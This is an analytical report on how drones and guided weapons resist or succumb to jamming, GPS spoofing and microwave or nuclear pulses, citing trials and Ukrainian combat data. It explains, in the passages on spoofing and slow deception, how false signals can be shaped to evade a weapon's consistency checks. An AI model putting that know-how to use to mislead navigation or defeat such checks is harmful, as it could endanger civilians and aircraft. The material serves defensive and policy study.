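On-board guidance takes over where the radio link is weakest. The pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the screen and hands control to a small computer with a camera, usually for the final few hundred metres. In the simplest systems described by Kostiuk and colleagues, the computer follows a patch that contrasts with its surroundings, without a trained model. More advanced systems recognise types of vehicle and can stay locked on in a cluttered scene. Both kinds have to match the drone they are fitted to, so crews can't move them to a different type of drone in the field.

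Under the American definition, such a weapon stops being semi-autonomous if the computer loses the chosen target and picks another by itself.

According to Tugendhat, half of the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 were meant to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than 1 per cent before. This is a purchasing goal and doesn't show how many such drones reached the front or hit anything. Kostiuk and colleagues report that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles compared with manual control, but they don't say by how much.

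The most recent figure is 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, which RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, bases on analysts' assessments. Ukrainian attack drones with a longer range, 30 to 200 km, carried out the strikes, homing in on targets semi-autonomously. We can't calculate a success rate without the number of launches. The strikes are also only indirect evidence that the guidance defeats jamming, because the drones' range and low price may explain much of their effect.

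On-board guidance helps a drone that loses its link 5 km from the target only if the drone can also navigate and search on its own. Adding those abilities makes the weapon more autonomous, and *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), a briefing from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes lethal autonomous weapons as partly a response to jamming. Such a weapon could still carry a slow radio link, with its signal spread across a wide band of frequencies, to receive an order to abort.

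## Can false or jammed satellite navigation lead a weapon astray?

A weapon that has lost its control link can continue only if it knows where it is, and most long-range drones and guided munitions use satellite signals to work out their position. The American Global Positioning System (GPS) is the best known of several networks that provide these signals. Receivers don't transmit, so using one doesn't reveal the weapon. But the signals are extremely weak, and the civil ones are easy to imitate.

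### Position from arrival times

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, and the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. For a GPS satellite 20,000 km away, the delay is about 0.07 seconds. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap one, so it also has to work out its own clock error. For satellite i,

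c(tᵢ − Tᵢ) = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where c is the speed of light, Tᵢ the time the signal left, tᵢ the time it arrived by the receiver's clock, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position and b the amount by which the receiver's clock is fast. The position has three coordinates, so with b there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a microsecond's error in one arrival time can shift the position by hundreds of metres.

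Each satellite's signal reaches the receiver with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A one-watt jammer 1 km away, with nothing in between, delivers about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts to the same antenna, or two million times as much. Satellite signals have a processing gain, like the spread-out commands in the previous section, but for the basic civil signal it is only about 20,000, so the jammer is still about 100 times stronger after processing.

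A jammed receiver normally reports that it has no fix, so the weapon can switch to another method of navigation or abort. Spoofing sends false signals that give the weapon a wrong position, which the receiver may report as fully reliable. Spoofing takes more skill than jamming because the attacker has to shift the signals' arrival times by different amounts that together fit one false position. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, the receiver's calculation treats the delay as clock error and the position doesn't change.

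A munition that flies to fixed coordinates will miss them if it has a false position. An autonomous weapon with a false position could instead search a village outside the area its operator has permitted and attack something there that resembles a target, even though all its software checks passed.

### The Texas experiments

On 19 June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to take over a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Department of Homeland Security had invited the test. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified Hornet Mini, a 4.5 kg helicopter of a kind police forces use. It cost $80,000, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*.

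The drone's autopilot held it in a hover about 18 metres up. The team sent signals from a hilltop 620 metres away that at first matched the real ones, then began to indicate a movement that wasn't happening. The autopilot corrected for this movement by flying the drone the opposite way. When the false signals indicated a climb, for example, the drone descended.

The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter instead of GPS. But its navigation software still used GPS for vertical speed, which let the team force it downwards in the last three demonstrations. A back-up sensor gives limited protection if the software still combines its readings with false ones.

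In tests at White Sands and at the university, the team achieved short-term control in three dimensions. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone drifting away, because an attacker who deceives the autopilot has to take over its job. To do that, the attacker needs to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time and predict how the autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that controlling a drone precisely is difficult, but making it crash is not. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could each build such a device from scratch with a year's work. A cheap commercial signal simulator could not have taken over as smoothly, but it could still have disrupted the drone's navigation.

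*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) counts a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually dictate the position and speed that its navigation system estimates. An overt attacker doesn't mind being noticed, while a covert one tries to evade detection by both the receiver and the software that compares GPS with other sensors. The paper's analysis suggests that a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. In the field test, however, control of the helicopter was rudimentary, and the navigation errors became so large that it crashed. There is therefore much stronger evidence that spoofing can bring down a drone than that it can covertly lead one to a chosen place.

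### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011, six months before the White Sands test, Iran captured an RQ-170 surveillance drone that the CIA was flying. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which switched it to an autopilot that depended on GPS. He said false coordinates then made it land in Iran as if it were returning to its base in Afghanistan.

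The drone's condition fits this story, because it had only minor damage to its undercarriage, as a rough landing might cause. The sequence is also technically plausible, since many drones return to base when they lose their link. The White Sands test later showed that false civil signals can control a drone, at least briefly.

But the RQ-170 should have been using encrypted military signals, which are very hard to forge, and Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian account "highly questionable". Some experts have suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged civil ones if the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS, but nobody has shown that it was. Landing the drone nearly undamaged would also have required the precise control that the Texas team found so difficult. A drone that malfunctioned and glided down could have ended up in much the same state.

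The University of Texas at Austin's announcement of the White Sands test, *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, described the fear of spoofing as "underscored — but not proven" by the Iranian case. Bhatti and Humphreys's *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* later reported no confirmed malicious attacks of this kind, so they evidently did not consider the claim established. The drone's flight records might settle the matter, but without them the case shouldn't count as evidence that an adversary can capture a military drone by spoofing.

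### Guided munitions in Ukraine

Most of the evidence from combat comes from munitions that are not autonomous and fly to coordinates a person has entered.

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers with GPS and inertial navigation. Kyiv Post, relaying the New York Times, reports on a confidential study of nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukraine fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share that hit fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal gives a fall from more than 50 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that the rate fell from 70 to 6 per cent within six weeks, according to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system is only about 2* (2024). All three accounts put the final hit rate below 10 per cent, but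 they differ on the initial rate and the speed of the decline.

Another doubt is that the reported costs don't seem to fit the initial hit rate of 55 per cent. The cost of a successful strike supposedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, and at worst one shell in 19 hit. That works out at $100,000 a shell, so a $300,000 strike would mean that one shell in three hit. Perhaps a successful strike often took more than one hit.

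The Ukrainian assessment blamed Russian jamming, but it also warned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody observed where many of them landed. According to Kyiv Post, hurried crews may have skimped on the shells' time-consuming programming, or the target coordinates may have been wrong. Some guided shells from other countries also became less accurate although they didn't use GPS, and nobody has explained why. Jamming probably accounts for much of the fall in accuracy, but the published figures don't show how much.

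JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, reached Ukraine in February 2023. Within weeks, bombs were missing by anything from 20 metres to 1.2 km. The US Air Force expects half of these bombs to land within 5 metres of the target with GPS, and within 30 metres without it if the bomb falls for no more than 100 seconds. Losing GPS after release doesn't explain a miss of 1.2 km. The 30-metre figure assumes that the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate position at release, but Russian jamming also disturbed aircraft navigation, so the bombs may have started with a wrong position. False signals or wrong target coordinates could also explain the miss. An improved version arrived in May, but Russia adapted and the hit rate reached a low in July. It was still above 60 per cent for much of the year.

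The GBU-39, a small American glide bomb, did far better. Nearly 90 per cent of those dropped hit their targets. The Ukrainian documents credit its small surface, which makes it hard to detect and intercept. That would explain why Russia rarely shot it down, but not why jamming had so little effect. Excalibur had also done well at first, and the GBU-39 had been in Ukraine for only about half a year when the assessments ended.

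### Diverted Shaheds

Russia's Shahed attack drones fly for hours towards coordinates set before launch, which gives defenders time to interfere. Ukraine uses a spoofing network called Pokrova to send them off course. Warrior Maven's *Ukraine jams re directs russian drone swarm attack* reports that observers of the Belarusian military counted 151 Shaheds entering Belarus in one month. An analyst quoted there says the drones end up in Belarus rather than back in Russia because spoofing bends their course gradually and can't simply turn them around. Some Shaheds have been tricked into landing, according to Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025).

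In dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine estimated the effectiveness of electronic warfare against*, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic warfare for the Ukrainian armed forces, estimated that it is 60 to 70 per cent effective against Shaheds. He also said that effectiveness is hard to assess. A drone that crashes in a field may have lost its way, run out of fuel or broken down. The air force's nightly totals don't help, because they combine drones it shot down with drones it "suppressed". In one attack in December 2025, the combined figure was 417 out of 466, including decoys.

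A diverted drone still carries its warhead and may hit people who have no part in the war. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones have strayed towards Finland and the Baltic states. Jamming and spoofing around the Baltic Sea also disrupt civilian ships and aircraft.

### Antennas that suppress interference

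Russia's main response has been a better antenna, the controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA). It has several elements side by side, and a signal reaches them at slightly different moments depending on its direction. A processor shifts and combines their outputs so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out while most of the satellite signals remain. With N elements, it can usually cancel N − 1 separate sources. The antenna also helps against spoofing, because false signals from one transmitter all come from the same direction, whereas the real satellites are spread across the sky.

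The maker of the Russian Kometa antennas claims that its four-element models increase resistance to interference by 40 to 50 decibels and shrink a jammer's radius by a factor of 100 to 300, according to Militarnyi's *Kometa*. The conversion is right for open space, where 40 decibels is a factor of 10,000 in power and therefore 100 in distance, so a jammer that used to work at 30 km would have to come within 300 metres. But this is a manufacturer's figure, and it can't hold if jamming arrives from more directions than the antenna can cancel.

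Since then, Russia has kept adding antenna channels and Ukraine has kept adding jamming. In early 2024 Russian engineers gave their glide bombs more channels, and a Ukrainian team called Night Watch answered an eight-channel version with eight-fold jamming, according to Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*. By June 2025 Russia was firing Iskander-K cruise missiles with 16 antenna elements, up from four, according to NV's *Russian cruise missiles now more resistant to jamming* (2025). Militarnyi's *More Resistant to Electronic Warfare* reports that in November 2025 the radio specialist Beskrestnov identified a Russian-made 16-element antenna on a jet-powered glide bomb. The newest model has 32 elements, according to Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model*. The company Harxon has reportedly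 been shipping antennas to Russia disguised as equipment for farm machinery.

These reports show what Russia installs but not how often the weapons then hit their targets. Adding antenna elements also raises the price and takes more power and space. Designers usually place elements about half a wavelength apart, which is nearly 10 cm for GPS, so a large array fits more easily on a missile or a Shahed than on a small quadcopter.

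### Encrypted signals

Military GPS signals follow a pattern that only a receiver with the secret key can predict. An attacker without the key can't forge them from scratch, but could still pick up genuine signals and retransmit them late. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming either, because noise doesn't have to match the pattern to drown out the signals.

Armies also have to manage the keys for the encrypted signal, as they do for data links. This is a particular problem for weapons given to allies. According to Kyiv Post, it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed fighters can pass the encrypted signal's benefits to a JDAM before release.

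Even the United States is still replacing its receivers. In March 2026 its air force began looking for a JASSM cruise missile receiver that can use M-code, a newer encrypted GPS signal, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Seeks Hardened Anti-Jam GPS Guidance for JASSM Cruise Missile* (2026). Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* reports that the army also wants an artillery shell that stays precise without GPS but doesn't expect it to enter service until fiscal 2030.

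Civil signals could carry a digital signature instead. The schemes available in 2012 would have left up to five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal, according to Shepard and colleagues, so a shell could land before the first check.

### Navigating without satellites

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam or forge it by radio. The computer adds up the readings of its accelerometers to get the weapon's speed, then adds up the speed to get its position. A small error therefore grows with the square of time. If an accelerometer is off by a constant amount a, the position error after time t is

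Δx = ½at²

A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the weapon ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres off after one minute and ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres off after ten. An error of 0.06 degrees in the computer's estimate of which way is down has the same effect, because the computer then counts 0.01 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration.

JDAM's 30-metre error after 100 seconds would correspond to a constant accelerometer error of 0.006 m/s² if there were no other source of error. Inertial navigation can therefore accurately guide a bomb that loses GPS shortly before impact, but not a Shahed that loses it hours before. An accelerometer 100 times more accurate would keep the error to 18 metres after ten minutes, but an army that launches thousands of cheap drones may not want to pay for such expensive instruments.

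Terrain or image matching can correct the drift in flight. A missile can measure the height of the ground along its path and match the sequence of heights to a stored map, or compare a camera's view of the ground with stored pictures. The Iskander-K navigates mainly by terrain matching and inertial navigation, and uses satellites only as an aid, so jamming its satellite receiver doesn't deprive it of its main guidance. Ukrainian officials similarly attribute the resilience of Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile to its two navigation systems besides GPS.

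Both methods need recent maps or pictures of the route, and both have trouble where one place looks like another, such as over flat fields or open water. Darkness, cloud or fresh snow can defeat a camera. An enemy can also try to deceive the camera or radar.

An uncrewed boat at sea could estimate its position by comparing the depth beneath it with a chart. Bhatti and Humphreys cite results suggesting that fairly coarse charts might give a position to within about 10 metres where the seabed varies enough, but detailed charts cover only a tiny part of the ocean floor.

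### Why slow deception is harder to detect

A weapon with two independent ways of finding its position can compare them and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a set limit. That limit is hard to set. Inertial navigation drifts even without interference, so a strict limit causes false alarms and makes the weapon reject good satellite signals.

A sudden jump is easy to spot. If the satellite position moves 500 metres in one second while the accelerometers register nothing, the receiver must be wrong. A false acceleration of 0.005 m/s² is harder to detect. It is half the sensor error in the earlier example, so the difference between the satellite position and the one calculated from the accelerometers stays within normal drift. After ten minutes, the satellite position is 900 metres off.

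The inertial back-up may also be wrong by then. Navigation software uses satellite positions to estimate and correct the errors of its accelerometers, so a slow enough deception can make it apply false corrections to an accurate sensor. The two systems then agree on a false position. Designers can keep a second inertial estimate that satellites never correct, but it drifts, so they must again decide where to set the limit.

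Humphreys' laboratory tried this kind of attack on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The team led it onto a parallel course hundreds of metres from the intended one, and nothing on the bridge showed the change, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*. Bhatti and Humphreys explain that the false drift can look like the effect of an ocean current. They found that even the best combination of compass, speed measurement and a model of the ship's motion could not reliably reveal a subtle attack before the ship was dangerously off course. A changing wind could hide an aircraft's drift in the same way.

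Carrying a second satellite receiver doesn't help, because the same false signals deceive both. As Bhatti and Humphreys put it, "fraud is different from faults", and ships carry spare receivers to deal with faults. Comparing radar echoes with a coastline or buoys is more useful, since the attacker would have to forge the echoes too, but the match is often poor even without an attack.

An alarm can warn that signals are false, but it doesn't give the weapon its true position. *SemperFi* (Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues) criticizes earlier detectors for this and proposes a drone receiver that tries to recover the genuine signals from underneath the false ones. A weapon without such a receiver has to give up the attack or continue on inertial navigation, whose error grows every second. An enemy who only wants to protect a target may be satisfied with either outcome, and could set off the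 alarm on purpose with crude false signals.

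## Can microwaves or an electromagnetic pulse disable a weapon?

A weapon that navigates by camera and ignores radio signals can't be jammed or spoofed, but a strong enough electromagnetic field will still drive unwanted currents through its circuits, even those not used for radio. An attacker can produce such a field with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth or with a high-power microwave weapon, which disrupts or damages electronics with intense microwave radiation.

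The press often uses "electromagnetic pulse" to refer to microwaves as well. Radasky and Savage complain about this in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid* (2010), because the two differ in almost every respect that matters for defence.

### A nuclear burst and a microwave beam

A nuclear explosion above about 30 km sends gamma rays into the atmosphere, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate a short, powerful pulse towards the ground. The pulse reaches everything in the explosion's line of sight. For a burst at height h, the affected area extends along the ground to a distance of

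r = R arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A burst at 100 km would therefore affect electronics up to about 1,100 km away in every direction.

A microwave weapon has a generator that produces the energy and an antenna that concentrates it into a beam. The power that arrives falls with the square of the distance, as it does with a jammer's signal. But the field strength, measured in volts per metre (V/m), is inversely proportional to distance, so a beam that produces 10,000 V/m at 100 metres produces 1,000 V/m at 1 km.

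| | High-altitude nuclear pulse | High-power microwave weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A nuclear explosion above about 30 km | A generator and antenna, often on a vehicle or in a container |
| Duration | Less than a microsecond for the sharpest part; slower parts last up to minutes | Typically 100 nanoseconds to microseconds per pulse, often repeated |
| Frequency | Mostly below 100 MHz | Mostly 300 MHz to 3 GHz |
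| Area affected | Everything within line of sight, up to a thousand kilometres or more away | Whatever is in the beam and close enough |

Some generators produce even shorter pulses, which spread their energy over a wide range of frequencies.

Anyone is unlikely to use a nuclear burst just to stop drones, since it would hit the user's own electronics and could start a nuclear war, but an army may still want weapons that survive such a burst. Microwave weapons are a more practical threat because their users can aim them and fire them repeatedly.

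### How the energy gets in

Engineers divide the entry paths into front doors and back doors. A front door is a part built to exchange signals with the outside world, such as an antenna or a sensor. A satellite receiver is especially exposed because its amplifier has to respond to very weak signals.

A back door is an unintended path, such as a cable, a seam in the casing or a gap around a connector. Wires act as accidental antennas. They pick up a field most efficiently when they are about half a wavelength long, at a frequency of

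f = c / 2l

where c is the speed of light and l the length of the wire. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of High-Power Electromagnetic Pulses Effect on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, apply this formula to a quadcopter that measures 27 cm from corner to corner and get about 556 MHz. In their simulations, the fields around the drone's wiring were often much stronger at 500 MHz than at 200 MHz.

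The formula also explains why a small drone is a poor antenna for a nuclear pulse. At 100 MHz, half a wavelength is 1.5 metres, longer than most of the wires in the drone. A ground station with long power and network cables picks up much more of the pulse, so it may fail even if the drone keeps flying.

A 2022 survey, *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study*, notes that high-power interference affects most electronics, even when the attacker has no specific information about them. This method is too crude to change a weapon's data in a chosen way, so microwaves can disable the weapon but can't steer it to a false target as spoofing might.

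### Upset, lock-up and permanent damage

The mildest effect is a temporary upset. A pulse adds a false voltage to a signal, so a circuit reads a 1 as a 0 or a motor briefly speeds up. The circuit works normally again as soon as the pulse ends.

In a lock-up, the pulse freezes a computer until something restarts it. Nothing has broken, so an inspector who later examines the weapon may see no sign of an attack.

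Permanent damage takes more energy. The current can burn out a transistor, melt the thin metal tracks on a chip or fuse the wires that connect the chip to its package. A technician then has to replace the part.

A brief upset of its electronics can be enough to make a quadcopter fall, because it needs continuous control of all four motors. A fixed-wing munition may glide through the same upset, and a ground robot or a gun at a fixed post can stop and restart. A field strong enough to bring down every quadcopter in a trial might therefore only delay other kinds of autonomous weapon.

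Unwanted currents could also set a weapon off. Radasky and Savage write that the 1967 fire on the American aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, which killed 134 people, started when the ship's radar acted on an aircraft with a degraded cable shield and made it fire its munitions at another aircraft. In the more common account, a power surge inside the aircraft caused the launch as the pilot switched from external to internal power, so the case is weak evidence about radar. In both accounts, a stray current fired a weapon without an order. Designers can reduce this risk by making the warhead respond only to a sequence of signals that random noise is very unlikely to produce.

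### What the susceptibility tests found

In published tests, the fields that disturbed drones ranged from tens to tens of thousands of volts per metre, depending on the signal and the drone. European rules require consumer drones to keep working in a continuous field of 10 V/m. In a test chamber, six popular models flew unsteadily at 20 V/m, and at 30 V/m they flew erratically or fell. This happened only when the field lined up with their wires, which were mostly horizontal, and a vertical field of the same strength had no visible effect. The drones worked again after the tests.

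Short pulses generally have to be much stronger, because each contains little energy. In one experiment, a field of 7,500 V/m crashed a drone's flight computer. Lee and colleagues hovered a 27 cm quadcopter, a cheap commercial model with a 3.7-volt battery, 5 metres from a generator that sent out five pulses a second. Each pulse lasted less than half a nanosecond and reached 55,000 V/m. The drone tilted, flipped over and crashed, but it worked again after someone switched it off and on.

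Indoor measurements with other pulses suggested that the interference disrupted the drone's motor control. The drone controls each motor with pulses of about 5 volts, and the interference added spikes of up to 54 volts. The spikes differed between motors, so the motors probably turned at different speeds and the drone lost its balance. The radio link showed no obvious fault. Disturbing a drone's sensors can also affect its motors. *Experimental Study on the Coupling Mechanism of Sensors* cites work by Lubkowski in which pulses disturbed a drone's accelerometer and the motor speeds then varied rapidly.

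Lee and colleagues report flights at only one field strength, 55,000 V/m, so a weaker pulse might also have brought down a drone. That was the field strength 5 metres from the generator. At 500 metres the same generator would produce about 550 V/m, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that would be enough.

*Susceptibility of electronic systems to high-power microwaves* (Bäckström and Lövstrand, 2004) summarised more than a decade of Swedish tests on military equipment, cars, computers and security systems, and concluded that microwave sabotage could work from up to about a kilometre away. Electronics have changed a great deal since then. Bäckström also cautions that tests at high field strengths usually cover only a small fraction of the possible frequencies and angles, so a weapon that survives a beam from the front at one frequency may fail when hit from the side at another.

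Permanent damage is harder to study than upset. A tester can measure how a circuit responds to a weak field and scale the result up, as long as the response stays proportional to the field. According to electronic.se's *Methodology for destructive HPM testing*, which describes work at the Swedish defence research agency FOI, the response is no longer proportional when damage occurs, so testers have to expose equipment to the full field and may destroy it. No complete standard method exists for testing complex systems, according to electronic.se's *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing*.

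*Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) reports the same gap for drones. Its model of a microwave weapon requires a value for the field strength that disables the target, but no standardised public dataset exists for any common class of drone. The model therefore uses an adjustable value based on earlier literature. Any single field strength quoted as the point at which drones fail is probably a generalisation from one drone model and one kind of pulse.

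### The Leonidas and RapidDestroyer trials

In the most widely reported trial, on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury in Indiana, the American company Epirus demonstrated its microwave weapon Leonidas to an invited audience from the US government and nine allied countries. Epirus (2025) reports that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown that day, including a swarm of 49 with a single pulse. Axios, the only news outlet present, confirms in *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) that all 49 quadcopters went down at once.

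Epirus's account of the other flights makes the result easier to judge. Leonidas disabled three drones on one side and then three on the other. It hit one of two drones flying close together, which a member of the audience had picked, and then the other. It dropped a single drone into a chosen safety zone, and disabled three drones at different distances at the same time. With the swarm, that makes seven engagements. If each had the same independent chance of failing, seven successes in a row would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to

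1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

or 35 per cent. The 61 drones tell us less than 61 separate tests would, because drones of the same type in the same beam are likely to fail together.

Epirus makes the weapon and published the results itself, although the audience could see the drones fall. It doesn't give the distances, the field strength at the targets or whether the drones had any shielding. It says the event took place "within site range restrictions" and was "optimized for in-person viewing", so the distances may have been shorter than in combat. The company calls the two types of drone representative of real threats but doesn't name them. It expects its newer version to have more than twice the range of the 2022 model used in Indiana. If range depended only on field strength, this would take more than four times the power, or a better antenna.

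In December 2025, a microwave weapon was tested against a drone that radio jammers can't stop. Chip.pl's *No to się porobiło* (2026) describes an Epirus video in which a vehicle-mounted version of Leonidas disables the drone, which is controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The cable protects the drone's commands from jamming, but it doesn't protect the motors and processor from microwaves. Magyar Hírlap's *Mikrohullám az ukrán fronton* (2026) reports that this was a US government test and that Epirus released the video on 13 January 2026. Because the video comes from the manufacturer and shows only one drone, it is evidence that the method can work, but not of how reliably it works.

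Britain has tested a radio-frequency weapon called RapidDestroyer. In the Ministry of Defence's trials, the weapon defeated swarms of eight drones and more than 100 drones in all, according to Magyar Hírlap, which cites a 2025 Financial Times report. That total leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show the success rate, nor does it show how well protected the drones were.

### From trials to use in 2026

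*The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) reports that a US Army microwave prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a swarm during another test in June 2026, at White Sands, New Mexico. A Pentagon task force has chosen five bases in the United States for a pilot programme with lasers and microwaves. In August the Army gave another company, ThinKom Solutions, a contract to supply and test a mobile microwave system, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army To Test Alecto Microwave System for Drones* (2026).

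These are tests and preparations. Scoles writes that such weapons "have long been more promise than combat reality" and that few have reached the field. The operational shots Scoles describes came from lasers. In February 2026, American border officials in Texas fired a laser at an object that may have been a party balloon. Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to the same border agency.

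Mistaken identity could be an even bigger problem with microwaves, because a wide beam affects every drone in it, including friendly ones. Epirus's demonstration with two neighbouring drones suggests that Leonidas can be selective, at least when its operators know which drone is which.

### What 80 decibels of shielding does

A closed metal box reflects and absorbs electromagnetic waves. Engineers express its effect in decibels, as they do for jamming, but power rises with the square of field strength, so the formula for fields has a factor of 20 instead of 10:

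S = 20 log₁₀(E_outside / E_inside)

and 80 dB corresponds to a factor of 10^(80/20) = 10,000. If the field outside is 50,000 V/m, a common assumption for the peak of a nuclear pulse, the field inside is

50,000 / 10,000 = 5 V/m

This is half the continuous field that consumer drones must withstand, so ordinary electronics would probably survive in the box.

The metal can be thin. Microwaves at 1 GHz penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre into aluminium, and kitchen foil is several times thicker. But the box around a weapon can't be completely closed, because it needs openings for the camera, cooling air, wiring and motor shafts. It also has seams where its parts meet.

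A rough textbook rule for a slot of length L, when L is shorter than half a wavelength λ, is

S ≈ 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L)

A seam that stays open for just 15 mm between two screws would have these effects on the 80 dB box:

| Frequency | Wavelength | Remaining shielding | Field inside, from 50,000 V/m outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MHz | 30 m | 60 dB | 50 V/m |
| 100 MHz | 3 m | 40 dB | 500 V/m |
| 1 GHz | 30 cm | 20 dB | 5,000 V/m |
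| 10 GHz | 3 cm | 0 dB | 50,000 V/m |

To keep the full 80 dB of shielding at 1 GHz, the box could have no slot longer than 0.015 mm. The table also shows that a box that protects against a nuclear pulse, whose energy is mostly below 100 MHz, may protect poorly against microwaves. A microwave beam may be far weaker than 50,000 V/m when it reaches the weapon, but the slot lets in the same proportion of it.

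Designers can close many of these gaps. Conductive gaskets seal the seams, and a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes lets air through while blocking waves too long to fit. A fine mesh over the camera keeps out microwaves but dims and blurs the picture, which may make it harder for the recognition model to identify a target. The shielding also needs maintenance, because dirt, corrosion or a missing screw can open new gaps after the weapon has passed its tests.

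An unprotected wire through the shielding wall can do more harm than a hole in it, because the wire collects current outside and carries it straight to the circuits. Every cable therefore needs its own barrier where it enters.

### Filters, surge protectors, optical fibre and restarts

A filter on a cable or antenna lets the wanted frequencies through and blocks the rest. It can't block a pulse at the frequency the antenna is meant to receive, and it may weaken the wanted signal slightly.

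Protection has to suit the kind of interference. Lee and colleagues tried ferrite beads, small magnetic rings that engineers often put on cables to suppress currents flowing the same way in both wires. The beads didn't help, because the harmful voltages appeared between the two wires. Twisted cables and foil around only some of the parts also failed to stop the drone from crashing. It kept flying only when the team wrapped everything except the propellers and antenna in aluminium foil. Shielding a whole drone is therefore possible, but a lasting shield with proper seams, cooling and connectors would be harder to build.

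A surge protector diverts current when the voltage on a wire gets too high. It has to react faster than the pulse rises, which is difficult when the whole pulse lasts less than a nanosecond. Fast protectors can also distort the rapid signals they are supposed to protect. A building can send the surge into the earth, but a flying drone has no connection to the ground.

Designers can replace some internal data cables with optical fibre, for example between a camera and the targeting computer. Fibre carries light and contains no metal, so it doesn't act as an antenna. But the converters at each end are electronic, and the camera still needs a metal power cable. These short fibres inside the weapon serve a different purpose from the long control cable on the drone that Leonidas disabled.

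A separate timer can restart a computer that locks up. The computer sends the timer a regular signal, and the timer restarts it if the signal stops. The timer costs little and weighs almost nothing, but a quadcopter that loses control at 100 metres hits the ground in about 4.5 seconds if we ignore air resistance, so the computer would have to restart and regain control before then. At five pulses a second, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the next pulse would arrive after 0.2 seconds and could interrupt the restart. The timer is also electronic, so it needs protection too.

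Restarting also creates problems at other layers. A weapon that navigates by inertia needs its last position and speed to calculate where it is after a restart. It also needs the message counter that protects it from replayed commands. Designers can save these values in protected memory, but the computer then has to update them continually.

Nyagudi's idea of spreading autopilot modules of different designs around the vehicle could help if the beam affects some parts more than others. But a beam wide enough to cover a swarm will cover every module on a single drone. Differences in the modules' wiring and shielding would then matter more than the distance between them.

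### Does autonomy protect a weapon?

Autonomy can give a weapon some protection against an electromagnetic pulse. A piloted drone can be lost if a pulse destroys only its radio receiver, but an autonomous weapon may be able to operate without one. Leaving out the radio altogether also removes an antenna through which a pulse could enter the electronics.

Lee and colleagues' experiment shows the limits of this argument. Their drone crashed with no obvious fault in its radio link, because the interference reached the wires that controlled its motors, and an autonomous drone needs those wires too. *High power electromagnetics HPEM as defense against drones*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer INT, presents the growing autonomy of drones as a reason to develop electromagnetic weapons, since these don't depend on the target having a radio link.

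Autonomy may also make the electronics more vulnerable. Vignard (2017), in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, notes that more independent decision-making requires more processing power, better sensors and more capable software. More sensors mean more openings and cables. Radasky and Savage write that dense electronics are becoming more susceptible as they work at higher frequencies and lower voltages, and the processors that run recognition models fit that description. If such a processor locked up, an autonomous weapon's mission could end even if its motors kept working, while a remote pilot who didn't rely on one could carry on by watching the screen.

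This part of the argument rests on general knowledge of electronics. A direct test would expose two drones of the same model, one with a targeting computer and one without, to the same pulses. A well-shielded computer might add very little risk, and the motor wires might fail first in both drones.

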